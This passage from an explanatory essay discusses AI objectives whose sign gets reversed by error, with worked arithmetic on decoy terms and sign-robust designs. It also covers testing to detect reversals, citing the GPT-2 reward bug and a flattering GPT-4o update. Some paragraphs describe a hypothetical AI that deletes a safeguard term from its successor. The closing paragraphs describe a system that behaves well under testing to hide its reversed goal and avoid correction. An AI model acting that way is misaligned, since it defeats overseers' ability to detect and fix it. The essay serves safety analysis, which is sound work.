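50 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p,

which is less than 40 once p is above about 1%. If the worst value in the system's objective were 0, the extorter would need to convince it that p was above 20%. A system that never gave in to threats would have no such problem, but its designers might not be certain that they had built one.

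### Decoys

One apparent remedy is to add a term W to the original objective V, so that U = V + W. In Yudkowsky's example, W scores a piece of paper with a certain meaningless code on it as worse than anything else in the world. If an error reverses U, the system fills the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. An extorter would also threaten to print the code, and the threat would work as well as before, but carrying it out would hurt nobody. The rule about explicit text at OpenAI had a slightly similar effect, since it drew the reversed model away from worse things it could have written.

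The decoy protects people only if the error reverses both terms. If it reverses V alone, the system maximises −V + W, so it avoids the pieces of paper and pursues the worst outcomes for people. The GPT-2 bug was an error of this kind, because it reversed the reward and left the penalty working.

Arbital gives a different reason why the decoy would fail. An AI able to rewrite itself would see that these pieces of paper would almost certainly never exist if its objective didn't mention them, so it would have a reason to delete W from its successor. Suppose U gives −1,000 to a universe full of the paper and −500 to the worst outcome for people. The first number has to be lower, or a reversed system would ignore the decoy. But the AI also uses U to choose its successor, and by that measure reversing a successor with the decoy is worse (−1,000) than reversing one without it (−500). The AI therefore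 prefers the successor without the decoy, even though reversing that successor would lead to the worst outcome for people.

Yudkowsky's fix is to choose an event that people don't care about but that would happen at least once anyway. Deleting W would no longer prevent every such event, so the AI would have a reason to keep W. Designers would have to give W a low enough weight that the AI put only a little effort into preventing these events and the rest into V.

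This works only if a reversal is unlikely enough. Suppose ten such events would happen naturally, a reversed successor would cause a trillion, and the worst outcome for people is as bad under U as half a trillion. If the chance of a reversal is one in a billion, keeping W leads to an expected 1,000 events. Deleting W leads to the ten natural events plus an expected harm equivalent to 500 more, or 510 in all, so the AI still deletes it. The AI would keep W only if the chance were below about one in 50 billion.

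Stuart Armstrong has suggested a function that leads to a good outcome with either sign. Let X be something trivial that the agent can set to 1 or −1, such as a switch, and let U run from 0 to 1. A maximiser of X × U sets the switch to 1 and a minimiser sets it to −1, but both make U as high as they can. Reversing the sign of U alone changes the product in the same way, so it does no harm either. But programmers often reverse a score between 0 and 1 by subtracting it from 1, as Wu and colleagues did. If they did this by mistake, the design would not protect against it, because an agent that maximises X × (1 − U) makes U as low as possible.

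### Leaving the worst outcomes out

Yudkowsky prefers a system that never represents fates worse than death. In his proposal, an early general AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid any side effects its operators hadn't approved. Because it would avoid trivial side effects as well as terrible ones, it wouldn't need to be told which are the most terrible. If people had to label bad outcomes for it, they would give death and everything worse the same label. Reversing the objective could still lead to everyone's death, but it wouldn't direct the system towards anything worse.

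The formula for GPT-2 shows how this could help in regularised training. If several kinds of text share the lowest score, reversing the reward multiplies the probability of each by the same factor, so their proportions stay as they were in the original model. The worst of them therefore don't become more likely relative to the others.

Ranking death and worse fates equally has a drawback even when nothing goes wrong. A reader objects on the Arbital page that such a system would be indifferent between them, so it may choose the worse one if it ever faces that choice. The reader adds that it wouldn't help a severely ill person who begged to die. Designers would have to judge whether reversals and extortion are more likely than situations in which the difference between death and a worse fate matters.

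The principle also conflicts with the popular aim in AI research of having a system learn human values in full. Yudkowsky accepts this and concludes that an early general AI shouldn't try to learn them in full. Another reader doubts that a system could learn what people value without learning as much about what they want to avoid, because value is mostly comparative. To learn how much someone values being free of pain, the system has to compare that with being in pain. Reward models are trained on such comparisons, though they could still rate all the worst outcomes as equally bad.

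Language models pose a further difficulty because their training text contains a great deal about what people dread, and leaving this information out of the objective doesn't remove it from the model. Limiting the objective still has some value, because simply reversing a limited objective would not single out the worst outcomes. But the experiments on emergent misalignment show that training can bring out behaviour that nobody put into the objective. Wang and colleagues suggest that their reversed rewards worked so easily because the model already contained a representation of misaligned behaviour.

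### Whether anyone would notice

A complete reversal is one of the easier errors to spot. If a delivery company's new system lost every parcel, someone would switch it off on the first day. The OpenAI team recognised their error as soon as they looked at the results. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends mostly on reversals that happen while nobody is looking, affect only part of a system, or occur after testing.

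The score reported during training does not reliably reveal a reversed objective, because a reversed system can get steadily better at the reversed task. A better check is to keep a set of examples whose ranking people agree on and rescore them after every code change. A reversal would change the correlation between the old and new scores from 1 to −1. The check has to cover the final quantity that training increases. If the GPT-2 bug was in the code that used the reward model's scores, as Writer's reconstruction implies, checking only the reward model would have missed it.

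Such tests can't catch an error made later. Suppose a system keeps learning from its users after release, and records a satisfied user as 1 and a dissatisfied one as 0. If a programmer swaps the two values in the database and forgets to update the learning code, the system will start learning to dissatisfy users, even if it passed every test before release.

An error in one component can also pass the tests. In 2025 an update to GPT-4o made it excessively flattering. According to course slides by Lambert, who teaches how to train models on human feedback, OpenAI had added a reward for users' thumbs-up ratings, which overpowered the main rewards. The automated test results looked good, and users in trials preferred the new version. Expert testers reported that it "felt off", but OpenAI had no test for flattery that could have blocked the release. No sign was reversed in this case, but a reversed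 sign in a component that ordinary tests would hardly ever use, such as a rule for emergencies, could be even harder to find.

A capable system might also behave well because it is being tested. If its designers would correct a reversed objective once they saw it, the system could achieve more of that objective by hiding it and, like many agents, might want to preserve its future choices. Similarly, the minimising dispatcher delivered its new customer's first parcel on time so that he would trust it with a valuable one. A trial with only ordinary parcels would not have revealed the problem.
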